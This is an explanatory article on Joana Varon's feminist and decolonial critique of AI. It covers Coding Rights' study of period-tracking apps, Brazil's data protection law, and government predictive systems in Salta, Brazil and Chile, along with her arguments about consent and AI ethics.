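# Joana Varon's feminist and decolonial critique of AI

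## Who is Joana Varon, and what did she work on before AI?

Joana Varon is a Brazilian researcher and activist who works on technology and human rights. She founded the feminist organisation Coding Rights, and with the Chilean researcher Paz Peña she created notmy.ai to question the AI systems Latin American governments use. She writes about AI as a matter of power, focusing on who builds the systems, who owns them, and which people they classify. She and Peña also published a paper on AI and consent in *Internet Policy Review*. Varon has taken her case to policy forums, including a consultation for the Americas on the UN's Global Digital Compact, where she gave a joint statement with Valeria Betancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications. She developed much of her argument in earlier work on surveillance, phone apps and data protection law.

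### From internet governance to Coding Rights

Varon is a lawyer with a degree in international relations, according to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. Her early work was policy research. In 2014 she was studying consumers' privacy rights in Brazil, Germany and China for Consumers International, and emerging economies' views on internet governance for the British group Global Partners Digital, according to her profile for that year's Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on how the internet is run. She also advised Rio's Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade on surveillance and digital security, according to her biography for the Berlin conference re:publica.

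Varon also did more activist work alongside her research. She co-created the website antivigilancia.org, and in 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, credited her under the name of Oficina Antivigilância ("anti-surveillance workshop") as a collaborator on a report on Brazil, EFF (2015). She had begun giving digital security trainings after WikiLeaks became known, and most of the people who answered the open calls were women. She recalled in Vice's *Your Menstrual App Is Probably Selling Data About Your Body* that she found it easier to talk about protection with them because feminists already discussed safe spaces and consent. Data protection law also relies on consent, and she concluded that uninformed or abused consent online was a feminist issue.

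Varon also worked on human rights in technical standards. According to her official biography, Coding Rights' *Joana Varon*, she was one of the researchers who started the human rights group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that let computers exchange data. Coding Rights helped develop the group's method in its first drafts and made a short documentary about the effort, *Net of Rights*. The premise of the work was that engineers settle questions of privacy and access when they design a protocol, well before any legislator sees the result.

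Coding Rights says it was founded in 2015, but Varon's 2014 forum profile already lists her as its founder director, and Vice gives the founding year as 2016. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made her a media fellow in 2017. According to GISWatch's *Joana Varon*, she later became a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society.

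The organisation is small, with six full-time employees when IFEX profiled it around 2018. Varon and Mariana Tamari are now its co-executive directors. According to Coding Rights' *Annual Report 2025*, the group works from a "collective, transfeminist, decolonial, and antiracist perspective of human rights". Transfeminism includes trans people and rejects a fixed division into two genders. Decolonial thought, which owes much to the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, seeks to undo hierarchies of power and knowledge that outlived colonial rule. The mission statement in Coding Rights' *Annual Report 2017* was narrower, emphasising gender and inequality between North and South.

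Varon told IFEX that the Coding Rights team first researches a technology and its effects on fundamental rights, then translates the findings for people outside the field, and finally considers what kind of code would embody other values. The organisation therefore produces legal analysis, zines, science fiction workshops and software. One of its tools, Radar Legislativo, lets users filter the bills on digital matters before Brazil's Congress and sends updates through a Telegram bot. Allied organisations in Argentina, Chile and Colombia told IFEX that they most valued how Coding Rights communicates, and they praised this more than its research.

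### Chupadados and the period apps

The method is clearest in Chupadados, "the datasucker", whose name plays on the chupacabra, a creature of Latin American legend that sucks the blood of farm animals. Varon and Natasha Felizi conceived the project, according to Coding Rights' *DATASUCKER*, and worked with partners in Brazil, Chile, Argentina, Mexico and Colombia. It launched in Portuguese and Spanish in late 2016 and in English a year later. Its contributors wrote about credit scoring, children's videos, dating apps, advertising to pregnant women and surveillance at the Rio Olympics.

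The best-known piece is *MENSTRUAPPS*, Felizi and Varon's study of apps that track menstrual cycles. They searched the app stores and got 1,116 results, or 225 after removing duplicates. They chose apps that had the most downloads or that the press and people around them mentioned most often, then read the terms of use and privacy policies and looked at each company's marketing and business model. They described four apps in detail.

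Glow, with around 3 million users, worried them most. Its policy allowed the company to share information with third parties, including health and fitness firms, and promised anonymity only in some cases. The company kept users' content after they stopped using the service. Advertisers could use cookies to learn whether a user belonged to their target group. In July 2016 the US magazine *Consumer Reports* also found a security flaw that let almost anyone who knew a user's email address access her data and private conversations through a function for couples.

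MyCalendar, from Hong Kong, had more than 50 million downloads and a short, generic privacy policy. The company denied having access to personal data, but the app requested the email address from the user's app-store login and access to photos and files. Maya, from India, had 6 million users and no privacy policy of its own, only its developer's general terms. It required an account and permission to read the phone's location and calendar.

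Clue came out best. People could use it without an account, and their data then stayed on their phones. If they registered, the company encrypted their personal details, stored them apart from the cycle data, and deleted accounts on request. It also gave anonymous data to universities such as Stanford and Oxford, with users' agreement.

Felizi and Varon concluded that all the apps depended on producing and analysing data to sustain themselves financially. This fits poorly with their own account of Clue, which carried no advertising and was funded by venture capital, including US$10 million in 2015. Vice's report on the study said "most" instead of "all", which is closer to the evidence. Privacy policies set out what a company reserves the right to do, and the two researchers did not measure what data actually left the phones. They also did not show any flow of data between Glow and Affirm,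 a lending company from the same incubator, though they discussed the two together and suggested that new mothers would soon need a loan.

The study is stronger on what the apps asked for and assumed. Users might record whether they had drunk alcohol, slept well, had sex or reached orgasm. In return, Varon told Brasil de Fato in *É seguro utilizar aplicativos de monitoramento de ciclo menstrual?* (2017), they got perhaps two answers: when their next period would come and when they were fertile. Most of the apps assumed that users wanted either to conceive or to avoid conceiving, which left out many lesbian and trans users. Felizi and Varon also counted entering this data as labour. They argued that it added to the care work women have long done unpaid, and that companies took the proceeds.

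They then turned to the "I accept" button. In feminist and queer circles, they wrote, informed consent assumes roughly equal power between the parties. An app that makes users accept everything or go without does not meet that condition. Varon and Peña developed this point in a longer study in 2019. But Felizi and Varon had already argued in 2016 that the problem went "far beyond the issue of consent", because an app could classify its users by stereotype even if they had all read the terms.

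Other Chupadados pieces also examined profiling. One, from June 2017, compared what Tinder, Grindr, Happn and OKCupid could collect and share under their terms of service. For another, Varon asked a friend to track the Facebook ads she saw during her pregnancy. Before the pregnancy, the friend had seen ads about politics and technology. Once she was pregnant, and before she had told her family, she saw only ads about pregnancy and motherhood. After the birth, she saw ads about getting back into shape and winning back her husband's interest. This is one woman's record with nothing to compare it to, so it illustrates how the profiling works but doesn't show how common it is.

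Coding Rights paired such exposures with practical help. *Safer Nudes*, which Vice describes as the group's first project, is a zine on how to take and send naked pictures without revealing one's identity. It offers an alternative to the usual advice that women who want to be safe should not take any. *Safer Sisters* put security tips into short animated images for people who would never read a full guide. The Transfeminist Network of Digital Care also treats security training as a form of mutual care.

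### The fight over Brazil's data protection law

When Varon spoke to Brasil de Fato in 2017, Brazil had no general data protection law. She thought it was no coincidence that the most protective app in the study came from Germany, where the legal standards were higher. Chupadados became material for a campaign by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of civil society groups that was pressing Congress for a law under the slogan "Seus Dados São Você" ("Your Data Are You"). Coding Rights worked with the coalition and took part in congressional hearings on the competing bills.

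Lucas Teixeira made the organisation's case at a panel of Brazil's Internet Forum, which Barbosa summarised in *Seus Dados São Você*. He said companies exchange details that look trivial, such as a pharmacy registration, and combine them into profiles that influence what an insurer charges or which options a person sees. He wanted a law that gave people control over their own information and firmly defined sensitive and anonymous data. To support the call for definitions, he cited a study in which date of birth, gender and postcode were enough to identify 87% of the US population, so a company can remove the names from a file and still leave most people in it identifiable.

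Ana Paula Bialer of Brasscom, an association of technology companies, disagreed. She argued that collecting data does no harm in itself and that the law should punish harmful use. She also said that tens of billions of connected devices would soon be in use, many without a screen to ask for consent. Miriam Wimmer, for the government, added that people tire of consent requests, which makes consent a fragile safeguard. Danilo Doneda, a law professor, partly agreed. He said that consent was one tool for giving citizens control, and that anyone who removed it had to replace it. He also described data as a projection of the person, an "electronic body" that the law should protect. Varon and Peña later used a similar term, "data body", for a person as represented in data. They treat it as part of the body, not as property that its owner can trade away.

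Congress unanimously passed the law, known by its Portuguese initials as the LGPD, in 2018. More than 80 stakeholder groups supported it, according to the Pathways Commission's *Brazil multi-stakeholder politics of data protection* (2019), so Coding Rights was not solely responsible for the result. The law adopted much of what the campaign had asked for. Global Partners Digital's *Data Protection on the Ground (#3)* (2018), a review to which Bruna Martins dos Santos of Coding Rights contributed, assessed it largely favourably. Organisations must have a specific and explicit purpose for processing data, be able to demonstrate meaningful consent where they rely on it, and report breaches. People may see the data held about them and object to automated processing. The rules bind public bodies as well as companies.

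The law still had three gaps. First, President Michel Temer vetoed the independent authority that was to enforce it, even though businesses and civil society had both wanted one. At the end of 2018 he created an authority by executive order but placed it under the presidency, according to IAPP's *Privacy and personal data protection in Brazil*. It has since become an agency, and is named as one in the record of a special session by the Senado Federal (2026). Second, the law's list of sensitive data covers sexual life but does not specifically mention gender identity, an omission that Costa, Gagliardi and Torres (2022) examined. Third, the law left public security and criminal investigation to separate legislation. Global Partners Digital thought that exception had good safeguards, while the Pathways Commission recorded public concern about weak safeguards against state surveillance.

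### From companies' data to governments' AI

The Chupadados project had covered the state from the outset. Coding Rights' *What is the Chupadados and where has it been?* argued that profiling had spread from technology companies to insurers, banks, public managers and the police, and that profiles had begun to determine who looked likely to commit a crime or fall into debt. The project's reporting on the police was more cautious. Dia Kayyali looked for the surveillance equipment that Brazil had bought for the Olympics and found that the police did not yet favour such tools.

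In 2017, Coding Rights began to treat algorithms as a subject of their own. It analysed the algorithm that Brazil's Supreme Court was to use to pick a new judge to oversee the Lava Jato ("Car Wash") corruption cases. With the MIT Codesign Studio, it held a one-day event in Rio de Janeiro on what transfeminist algorithms would look like. In that year's annual report, Varon wrote that AI would soon merge computing power with "our bodies and senses", and she asked what values people wanted to bring to it. She also repeated a view circulating at the time, that a few monopolistic companies had more power to impose "neocolonial policies" than any state had ever had. The sociologists Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias soon used the term "data colonialism" for a related argument, that taking personal data for profit continues the colonial taking of land, labour and resources.

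AI was central to Varon's work by the time she described it for a feminist directory, in A+ Alliance's *Joana Varon*. She presented a project on "decolonising AI" and the card deck that became the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies as continuations of the 2019 research on consent. Both were meant to question the "matrix of domination", a phrase the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins coined for the way race, class, gender and other systems of power interlock. The systems Varon lists are capitalism, heteropatriarchy, white supremacy and colonialism.

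Governments' use of automated systems prompted Varon's work on AI. In 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned of the digital welfare state, his term for social protection run through data and automated systems that identify, monitor and sanction people. Felizi and Varon's study of period apps had ended by advising users to choose an app that works without an account and to block its access to the rest of the phone, but people who apply for a state benefit cannot choose another provider. Varon and Peña set out to examine government systems of this kind in notmy.ai.

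## What did Varon and Peña find in AI systems used by Latin American governments?

### The map and the seven categories

Varon and Peña began by mapping government AI projects in Latin America. They did desk research and sent a questionnaire to digital rights networks across the region, and by April 2021 they had recorded 24 projects in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay, as they explain in Coding Rights' *Not My AI*. The projects covered the courts, education, policing, social benefits and public health, and several were still pilots. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) supported the research through its Feminist Internet Research Network.

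Varon and Peña warned that their map was meant to show general trends and was not comprehensive, since governments often announce such projects prominently and then publish little about them. Researchers at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez have since counted 117 public algorithms in that country alone, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025). The map also contains only projects that Varon and Peña already thought likely to harm gender equality, so its 24 cases can't show what share of public AI in the region is harmful. APC's press summary presents the likely harm in these projects as a finding of the research, although it was the condition for including them.

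Varon and Peña then drew up the oppressive AI framework, a list of seven categories for judging whether a public system is likely to automate oppression. They based it on critical literature, much of it from the United States, and on their own case studies. The categories are:

- Surveillance of the poor: the state turns poverty into machine-readable data and uses it to decide who gets help. Wealthier people more often deal with a human being.
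- Embedded racism: systems reproduce existing racial hierarchies while looking more objective than the people they replace.
- Patriarchal design: systems sort people into two genders and build in stereotypes about women, families and sexuality.
- Colonial extraction of data bodies and territories: companies treat personal data as a free raw material, and the hardware needs minerals such as lithium, often from places with conflicts over land.
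- Automation of neoliberal policy: software helps governments narrow welfare to selected recipients and attach conditions to it.
- Precarious labour: badly paid workers label images and clean databases out of sight.
- Lack of transparency: the public cannot check how a system works, who runs it or what it does.

### Salta: predicting teenage pregnancy

Their best-known case comes from Salta, a province in north-western Argentina. They first criticised it in a 2019 essay for the yearbook GISWatch, which Global Voices also published as *Decolonising AI* (2020). According to Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit that studies algorithms, the provincial government joined with Microsoft in June 2017 to create two tools, one to predict teenage pregnancy and the other school dropout. Teenage pregnancy was a concern in Salta, where more than 18% of births that year were to mothers under 19.

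Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos*, reconstructed how the pregnancy tool worked. The province and civil society groups had surveyed low-income neighbourhoods of the city of Salta in 2016 and 2017, collecting data on 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. For minors, the surveyors asked heads of household for consent. The records covered age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability, neighbourhood, the number of people in the home, whether the bathroom had hot water, and whether the girl was or had been pregnant. Microsoft's software used these records to build a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the one before. It produced a list of names, each with a probability of pregnancy.

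The algorithm only supplied a list of cases for staff at the Ministry of Early Childhood to follow up. But the ministry never specified what the follow-up would involve. When an interviewer asked whether it included sex education and contraceptives, the official in charge said only that the ministry passed the results to the relevant departments.

The survey had collected no data on contraception, sex education or sexual violence, and none from boys or men. Varon and Peña objected that this made girls alone responsible for pregnancy. They added that a pregnancy in a girl of ten could only result from sexual violence, and that the system was therefore in effect predicting who would be a victim.

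Microsoft presented the project as a pioneering use of AI. The company said in its announcement, quoted in English by TNI (2023), that people gave their data "voluntarily" and that the algorithms would "warn the government" of likely problems. Ana Pérez Declercq, who directs an observatory of violence against women, doubted that poor families could easily refuse, since they relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk (WIRED, *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy*, 2022).

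The system became national news on 11 April 2018, when the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that it could identify a girl who was "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy, by name and address, five or six years ahead. Congress was opening hearings on legalising abortion that week, and Urtubey opposed legalisation. The programme showed him on a split screen beside live footage of a protest for abortion rights, as Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio recount in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (2023). Fundación CONIN, a charity against child malnutrition, was one of the project's partners, and its founder, Abel Albino, later testified against the abortion bill. UNICEF and the housing charity Techo also took part.

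Varon and Peña argued that the promise of prediction gave opponents of abortion the "perfect excuse" to call safe abortion laws unnecessary. Hagerty and colleagues read them as making a stronger claim, that the platform's makers designed it to counter the bill. The evidence for that claim is thin, because the partnership predates the hearings and Hagerty and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far Albino was personally involved in the design. The broadcast shows the governor promoting the tool during the debate, which is enough to support Varon and Peña's point about its political use.

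### What the Buenos Aires laboratory found

The main technical criticism came from the applied AI laboratory (LIAA) at the University of Buenos Aires. Its researchers worked from a description of the system that Facundo Davancens, a Microsoft developer, had posted on GitHub. *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) sets out three faults they found in the system.

The first fault inflated the results. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 girls will become pregnant. A model that flags nobody would be 90% accurate, because it would be right about the other 900, but it would miss every girl it was supposed to find. Developers often deal with this imbalance by adding artificial records to the smaller group. Davancens used a method called SMOTE, which produces near-copies of existing records. In this example, eight near-copies of each of the 100 records would bring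 the smaller group up to 900 as well.

This is a normal technique, but Davancens applied it too early. A fair test uses records that played no part in training the model. He made the near-copies before randomly splitting the records into a training set and a test set, so many of the pregnant girls in the test set had near-copies in the training set. If the test set held 30% of the records, the chance that none of a given record's eight related records were in the training set would be below one in 10,000. A model could then score well by memorising individuals. LIAA's researchers pointed out that even a model given only the girls' first and last names would do very well on such a test.

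Varon and Peña concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy. The ministry's technology coordinator had put it at almost 90% in the pilot, and the developers claimed that 98.2% of its predictions were correct, according to WIRED. The province published no official data to support either figure.

The second fault was in the survey answers. Families often hide teenage pregnancies or end them in secret, so the records probably included more pregnancies from some parts of society than from others. LIAA's researchers considered this problem insurmountable, because better software can't recover answers people never gave. The contrast they drew between privileged and poor families matters less here, because the data came mainly from poor areas. But girls in those areas also had reasons to keep quiet, especially while abortion was illegal in most circumstances.

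The third fault was that the survey recorded a girl's living conditions on the day of the interview, along with whether she was or had ever been pregnant. To predict a pregnancy five or six years ahead, the developers would have needed information collected that long before it happened. The laboratory wrote that, at best, the system could tell whether a girl was or had been pregnant. This undercuts the governor's claim, whatever the accuracy figure was.

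LIAA's researchers never had access to the system, so one of them, Luciana Ferrer, qualified her criticism in El Cronista's *¿Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas?*. She said that if the developers had really followed the published description, the work contained an error, and people who took more care could do it better. Varon and Peña used LIAA's critique as evidence against the project's accuracy, but they also objected to making such predictions about girls at all.

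In September 2018 the World Wide Web Foundation, a group that campaigns for an open internet, urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's effects and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy. According to Hagerty and colleagues, the ministry did none of this. Pedace and colleagues note that officials seem to have stopped promoting the programme after the provincial government changed in 2019. In February 2022 it was still unclear whether anyone had formally ended it.

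Varon and Peña also wrote that the system had spread to the provinces of La Rioja, Chaco and Tierra del Fuego, and to La Guajira in Colombia. Their evidence for Tierra del Fuego is a Salta government announcement from May 2016, a year before the agreement with Microsoft on the predictive tools. So the province may have adopted only Salta's platform for collecting social data, and any use of the pregnancy model would have come later.

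### Projeto Horus in Brazil

The Salta project reached Brazil, at least as a trial. In September 2019 the Ministry of Citizenship signed a six-month agreement with Microsoft to test AI tools for Criança Feliz ("Happy Child"), a federal programme for early childhood. The press called the project Projeto Horus. The first city in the trial was Campina Grande, in the north-eastern state of Paraíba, and officials from Salta attended the opening meeting.

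Varon and Peña obtained the agreement through freedom of information requests. The ministry wanted a "diagnostic mechanism" to detect social vulnerability and guide preventive policy. It cited Microsoft's experience in Salta, although LIAA's criticism was already public. Neither side paid the other, and Microsoft accepted no responsibility for the legality, reliability or usefulness of the data and services involved. The ministry listed three data sources, all from Brazil's social assistance system, including the Cadastro Único, the national register of low-income families.

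The two researchers then asked for the results. In December 2020 the ministry replied that it had no information on margins of error. It also said it could not supply statistics on the technology's use and effectiveness because Criança Feliz was not using it. A Microsoft representative had agreed to an interview, but it was cancelled after the researchers sent questions about the results and the datasets.

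The ministry replied that the trial had expired and that no families were subject to the tool. Varon and Peña answered that a government that tests a product on citizens' data owes the public an account of the test, whether or not it later uses the product. The agreement supports them, since it made both parties responsible for evaluating the results. They were less careful in calling the episode digital colonialism, because nobody had answered their questions about whether Microsoft received the databases or used them to train its systems. The documents also do not show whether Horus ever scored any children.

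### Chile's Sistema Alerta Niñez

Varon and Peña had much more material on Chile. President Sebastián Piñera announced an early warning system for children in March 2018. The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology and GobLab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez won the public tender to design it, and the Ministry of Social Development and Family ran the pilot in its new Local Childhood Offices. According to *Childhood Alert System* (2021), a study by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, the aim was to estimate the risk that a child's rights would be violated and to intervene before it happened.

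The system is a predictive risk model that scores children by how likely their rights are to be violated. To build it, the developers looked back at the records of children whose rights had already been violated to see which individual, family and neighbourhood conditions had come first. The model then scores each child in the ministry's current records by checking for the same conditions. The ministry could run it every month, for example, and staff could use the scores to decide which of the families they already knew to help first, and to contact high-scoring families who had no link to any programme.

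The government defended the tool by saying that staff make the decisions and the score is one input among several. In replies to information requests, officials said the offices relied mainly on alerts from people who work directly with children. Alejandra Candia, then undersecretary of social evaluation, said the tool would let the state reach children in time to prevent harm that is often irreversible. This is a serious argument, because an office with more families than staff has to choose whom to visit first, with or without software.

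Varon and Peña replied that officials had designed the offices around the software, and that caseworkers might feel pressure to treat its score as a neutral fact. They acknowledged that this would be hard to prove, because no one had studied how caseworkers used the scores. They also argued that the system continued a policy dating from the Pinochet dictatorship, in which the state selects individuals for help but does not address the causes of poverty. As evidence, they cited officials' language about detecting the first "symptoms" of dropout, drug use or crime, which likens poverty to a disease in the family.

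The developers addressed race and class in a 2019 report that Varon and Peña quote at length. On race, they wrote that in Chile "frankly, we do not see similar concerns". Children's rights groups had raised that concern in January 2019, warning that the system could stigmatise Indigenous and migrant families, so the developers were wrong at least about the public debate. On class, they advised staff to look more carefully for risk factors when the model flagged a wealthy family. They also recommended contacting families "with a positive formulation". Varon and Peña took this as a plan to hide the risk score, but in the same sentence the developers told the ministry to weigh positive wording against the need for transparency.

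A few months into the pilot, the government saw a need to check the data and the model for bias. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for an audit by the Spanish firm Eticas Research Consulting, but the government refused to release the results. Derechos Digitales also found no public documentation of how well the models performed, and in *IA e Inclusão* it raised doubts about which outcome the model was predicting.

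Varon and Peña also drew on two disputes over earlier work by the Auckland team. One concerned Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the team's model helps staff screen calls about possible child abuse. The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in a book that poor families would get higher scores and more scrutiny because the county had data on families who used public services but not on those who paid for private help. The county published a point-by-point rebuttal, and the developers told the Chilean government that her book was an exception to generally positive reports. Her objection partly applies to the Chilean model because it also depends on state records, though its stated purpose was to offer support.

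The New Zealand case is weaker support for their argument. Between 2011 and 2015 the government there worked on a model to predict child maltreatment from birth, but never put it into use. The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped a study that would have compared the model's predictions with what later happened to the children, writing "Children are not lab rats". She was apparently concerned that researchers would identify children at risk and do nothing for them. Chile's government promised to act on its scores, so it could have accepted her objection and still gone ahead with its system.

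As the Chilean system moved from the universities into the offices, it became a platform on which staff register and monitor the cases of high-risk children, according to Derechos Digitales. The offices have expanded under a 2022 law on children's rights, and all 345 communes in the programme are due to have one, according to the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Informe Tercer Trimestre 2025* (2026). This expansion does not show that staff still use the risk score.

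### How well the cases fit the framework

Varon and Peña concluded that Salta and Horus fit all seven categories and that the Chilean system fits most of them, as far as they had looked. They did not go through the categories one by one. The table compares each category with the evidence in the cases.

| Category | Salta and Horus | Sistema Alerta Niñez |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of the poor | Strong: survey of low-income areas in Salta, welfare databases in Brazil | Strong: scores drawn from the ministry's social records |
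| Embedded racism | Partial: ethnicity among the inputs in Salta, no error rates by group | Partial: warnings from children's groups, no error rates by group |
| Patriarchal design | Strong for Salta, nothing specific for Horus | Weak: almost nothing on gender |
| Colonial extraction | Partial: a foreign company's role, nothing on minerals or land | Partial: doubts about families' consent, nothing on minerals or land |
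| Neoliberal policy | Partial: talk of optimising resources in Brazil, no spending figures | Partial: a long historical argument, no spending figures |
| Precarious labour | None | None |
| Lack of transparency | Strong: no published accuracy or results | Strong: audit withheld, though the government released manuals and the developers' report |

The clearest problem is the empty row for precarious labour. Varon and Peña cite general research on data labelling but don't say who did this work in Argentina, Brazil or Chile. The people who went from house to house in Salta with tablets and phones would have been an obvious group to study. On race, Hagerty and colleagues later strengthened the Salta case by showing that officials also collected data in an area where most residents were Wichí, an Indigenous people. This is evidence of unequal surveillance, but it doesn't show that the model made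 more errors about Wichí girls.

Horus should be judged separately from the Salta system. The Brazilian documents support the charges of secrecy and of using poor people's data for a trial, but they describe no model that could be checked for racism or sexism.

The framework also has no weights or threshold, so it does not distinguish a system that fits one category from a system that fits all seven. Some categories would apply to almost any system, since every computer contains mined metals. Varon and Peña call the list a work in progress and "a general guide for questions", which is a fair description. They also say that a system is likely to be oppressive if it neither exposes the powerful nor involves its users in development. This implies that some systems could pass, but they tested none that might. Felizi and Varon's earlier study of period apps was more discriminating because it compared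 four products and found one clearly better than the rest. The two case studies fit the seven categories well partly because Varon and Peña drew on those cases to develop the categories.

None of the cases includes a measurement of harm to a particular girl or family. Varon and Peña inferred harm from the design, data and politics around each system, and usually signalled this with words such as "likely" and "potentially". *Not My A.I* (Varon and Peña, 2022), a version for Harvard's Carr Center, still referred to projects "likely to pose harm". Governments have not published evidence that the tools prevented a pregnancy or protected a child, either. For Chile, Varon and Peña pointed to the lack of a study on how caseworkers make decisions when they have a score in front of them.

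## Why do they reject consent and AI ethics as remedies, and what do they propose instead?

Microsoft said that people in Salta had given their data "voluntarily". Varon and Peña object to treating a person's agreement as permission when that person could not realistically refuse, though they do not reject consent altogether. They first worked out this general argument for online platforms.

### Consent and the power to refuse

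The argument in *Consent to our Data Bodies* (Peña and Varon, 2019) begins with feminist writing on sex. Peña and Varon drew on the scholar Yolinliztli Pérez, who observed that criminal law treats consent as the act of a free and rational individual, even though a woman's "no" to a harasser often has no effect. For Pérez, the basic issue is whether a woman has the possibility of consenting or refusing at all. The feminist writer Sara Ahmed describes people without that possibility as "deprived of no", and Peña and Varon applied her phrase to anyone who must accept a platform's terms to use it.

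They then compared the conditions feminists set for consent with those in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Both lists require consent to be active, clear, informed, specific, freely given and reversible. The feminist list adds that consent should be mutual and continuous, and that it depends on history, circumstances and equal power between the parties. Online, companies treat one click on "agree" as proof of every condition. The comparison is a little unfair to the GDPR, whose preamble rules out consent as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority is involved.

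Peña and Varon divided other critics into reformers and "consent agnostics". Reformers want shorter privacy policies and more options than yes or no. The agnostics think such repairs will fail, partly because companies that use machine learning cannot predict what they will later infer from the data. One of them, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, would set limits on how data may flow in each area of life, such as health or education, instead of trying to perfect consent. Peña and Varon leaned towards the agnostics but still asked for technologies that let people express every condition on the feminist list, though they did not design one. The launch text, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ability to Say NO On the Internet* (2019), presented the study as more a "critical provocation" than a recipe.

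Varon and Peña's *Artificial intelligence and consent* (2021) extended the argument to welfare. Consent is meaningful only if a person can refuse. People who apply for a benefit must hand over their data to get it, and no other provider offers it, so their signatures do not make the processing legitimate.

Their first example is SISBÉN, the survey-based system Colombia uses to decide who qualifies for social benefits. Varon and Peña cite the researcher Joan López, who found that people had to let the state share their answers with other databases under threat of losing their benefits. López called this a policy that sows fear.

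In Chile, families had to sign a letter of acceptance to receive the benefits of the child alert programme, and they got no clear information about how officials would use their data. The government's guidelines also included a sample refusal letter, in which the family declared that it had decided "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service". Varon and Peña read this wording as pressure to stay in the programme.

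The Colombian example is stronger because people there risked losing social benefits in general, while a Chilean family that refused lost only what one programme offered. Varon and Peña do not report how many Chilean families refused or what happened to them. But the Chilean model also drew on databases the government already held, so a child might still receive a score even if the family turned down the service.

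The argument shows that these signatures prove little, but not that the state must stop processing the data. Consent is only one of six legal bases in the GDPR, and Brazil's law is similar. A ministry can instead claim to act in the public interest, as tax offices and schools do every day with data from people who cannot refuse. Varon and Peña saw this problem and asked whose interest a system serves if it automates historical inequalities. The question is fair, but it assumes that the system does automate them, which their case studies only partly established. Once a government relies on public interest, the dispute is about how the system helps or harms people, and neither side has much evidence on that.

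### Who would consent collectively?

Varon and Peña want groups to take part in the decision before anyone builds the system. Their model is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007. Under its Article 10, states may not relocate Indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent, an agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, the option of return. Varon and Peña describe this as collective, ongoing and retractable consent. The article has no procedure for withdrawing consent, and the option of return is the closest it comes to retraction.

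Varon and Peña note in a footnote that critics object to the declaration because states negotiated it. These critics say it treats Indigenous peoples as subjects to whom states grant rights, when they were nations before those states existed. Varon and Peña ask why one party should be left "giving consent" when it could shape the terms of the encounter. The same objection would apply to a ministry that designed a scoring system before consulting the families it planned to score.

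Varon and Peña do not settle who would speak for the group. An Indigenous people often has a territory and its own authorities, but the people in a welfare database may have nothing in common except an income below the state's eligibility threshold. Neighbourhood associations or children's rights groups could represent these families, but the families did not elect them. The 2019 study borrowed Ahmed's suggestion that people in safer positions may have a duty to say no on behalf of others. This could help families who fear losing a benefit, but it could also let activists refuse a service that those families want.

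Members of the group may also disagree, as when a neighbourhood votes for a risk model and one mother objects. If her data is part of her body, as Varon and Peña hold, it is hard to see how her neighbours could consent for her. One solution is to require both individual and collective consent. *The compost engineers and/sus saberes lentos* (Varon and Egaña Rojas, 2024) reproduces a rule of this kind from the Fungi Foundation, a conservation group, for research involving Indigenous and local communities. But under such a rule, a family that wanted an earlier visit from a caseworker would still lose it if the neighbourhood voted against the model.

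Kovacs and Jain, in *Informed consent*, also treat data as part of the body, but they would rebuild consent on that basis. They draw on the political theorist Carole Pateman's criticism of "property in the person", the idea that people own their abilities and can sell them like goods. A worker cannot send her labour to the factory and stay at home. Kovacs and Jain argue that data is similarly tied to the person, and that whoever controls it gains power over her. Their examples include the Indian state of Karnataka, which made people in Covid quarantine send hourly selfies with their location, although many would have found an hourly visit from an official unacceptable.

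Some critics of consent would replace it with rules that hold companies accountable for how they use data. Kovacs and Jain reply that this makes sense only if data is merely a resource. They propose principles for lawmakers and designers, with changes to how organisations collect and use data and more protection for vulnerable people. Their proposal is more useful to legislators than Varon and Peña's. However, even with better consent rules, a government would still have to decide whether it should build a system at all.

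Kovacs and Jain also give a good reason for collective decisions. A social network can use friends' posts to guess the sexual orientation of someone who never joined, so her own refusal protects her very little. A risk model trained on other families' records creates the same problem.

### Why AI ethics starts too late

Published AI ethics principles mostly concern how to make systems fair, transparent and accountable. Varon and Peña think a government should first have to explain why it needs a system and who will profit from it. They borrow a question from Julia Powles and Nissenbaum: "Which systems really deserve to be built? Who decides?" Varon and Peña write that "there is no bias to be corrected" in systems like those in Salta and Chile, because governments should not have considered building them. They also ask why nobody is piloting an AI that predicts which rich young politicians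 will become corrupt.

Their claim about profit is less careful. They write that every public AI project in the region involving companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google adds to the companies' databases and helps improve their systems. That may be true of some projects, but they do not show it for each one.

There is a good case for the remedies they distrust. Asking whether to build a system does little for people it already scores, who need to know how often it is wrong and how to challenge it. Much of the best evidence against the Salta model came from a technical review by the Buenos Aires laboratory, and an audit of the Chilean model would have been useful if the government had published it. Correcting bias can also work. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and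 the companies they tested then released more accurate versions. Varon and her collaborators can reply that more accurate facial recognition also makes surveillance more effective.

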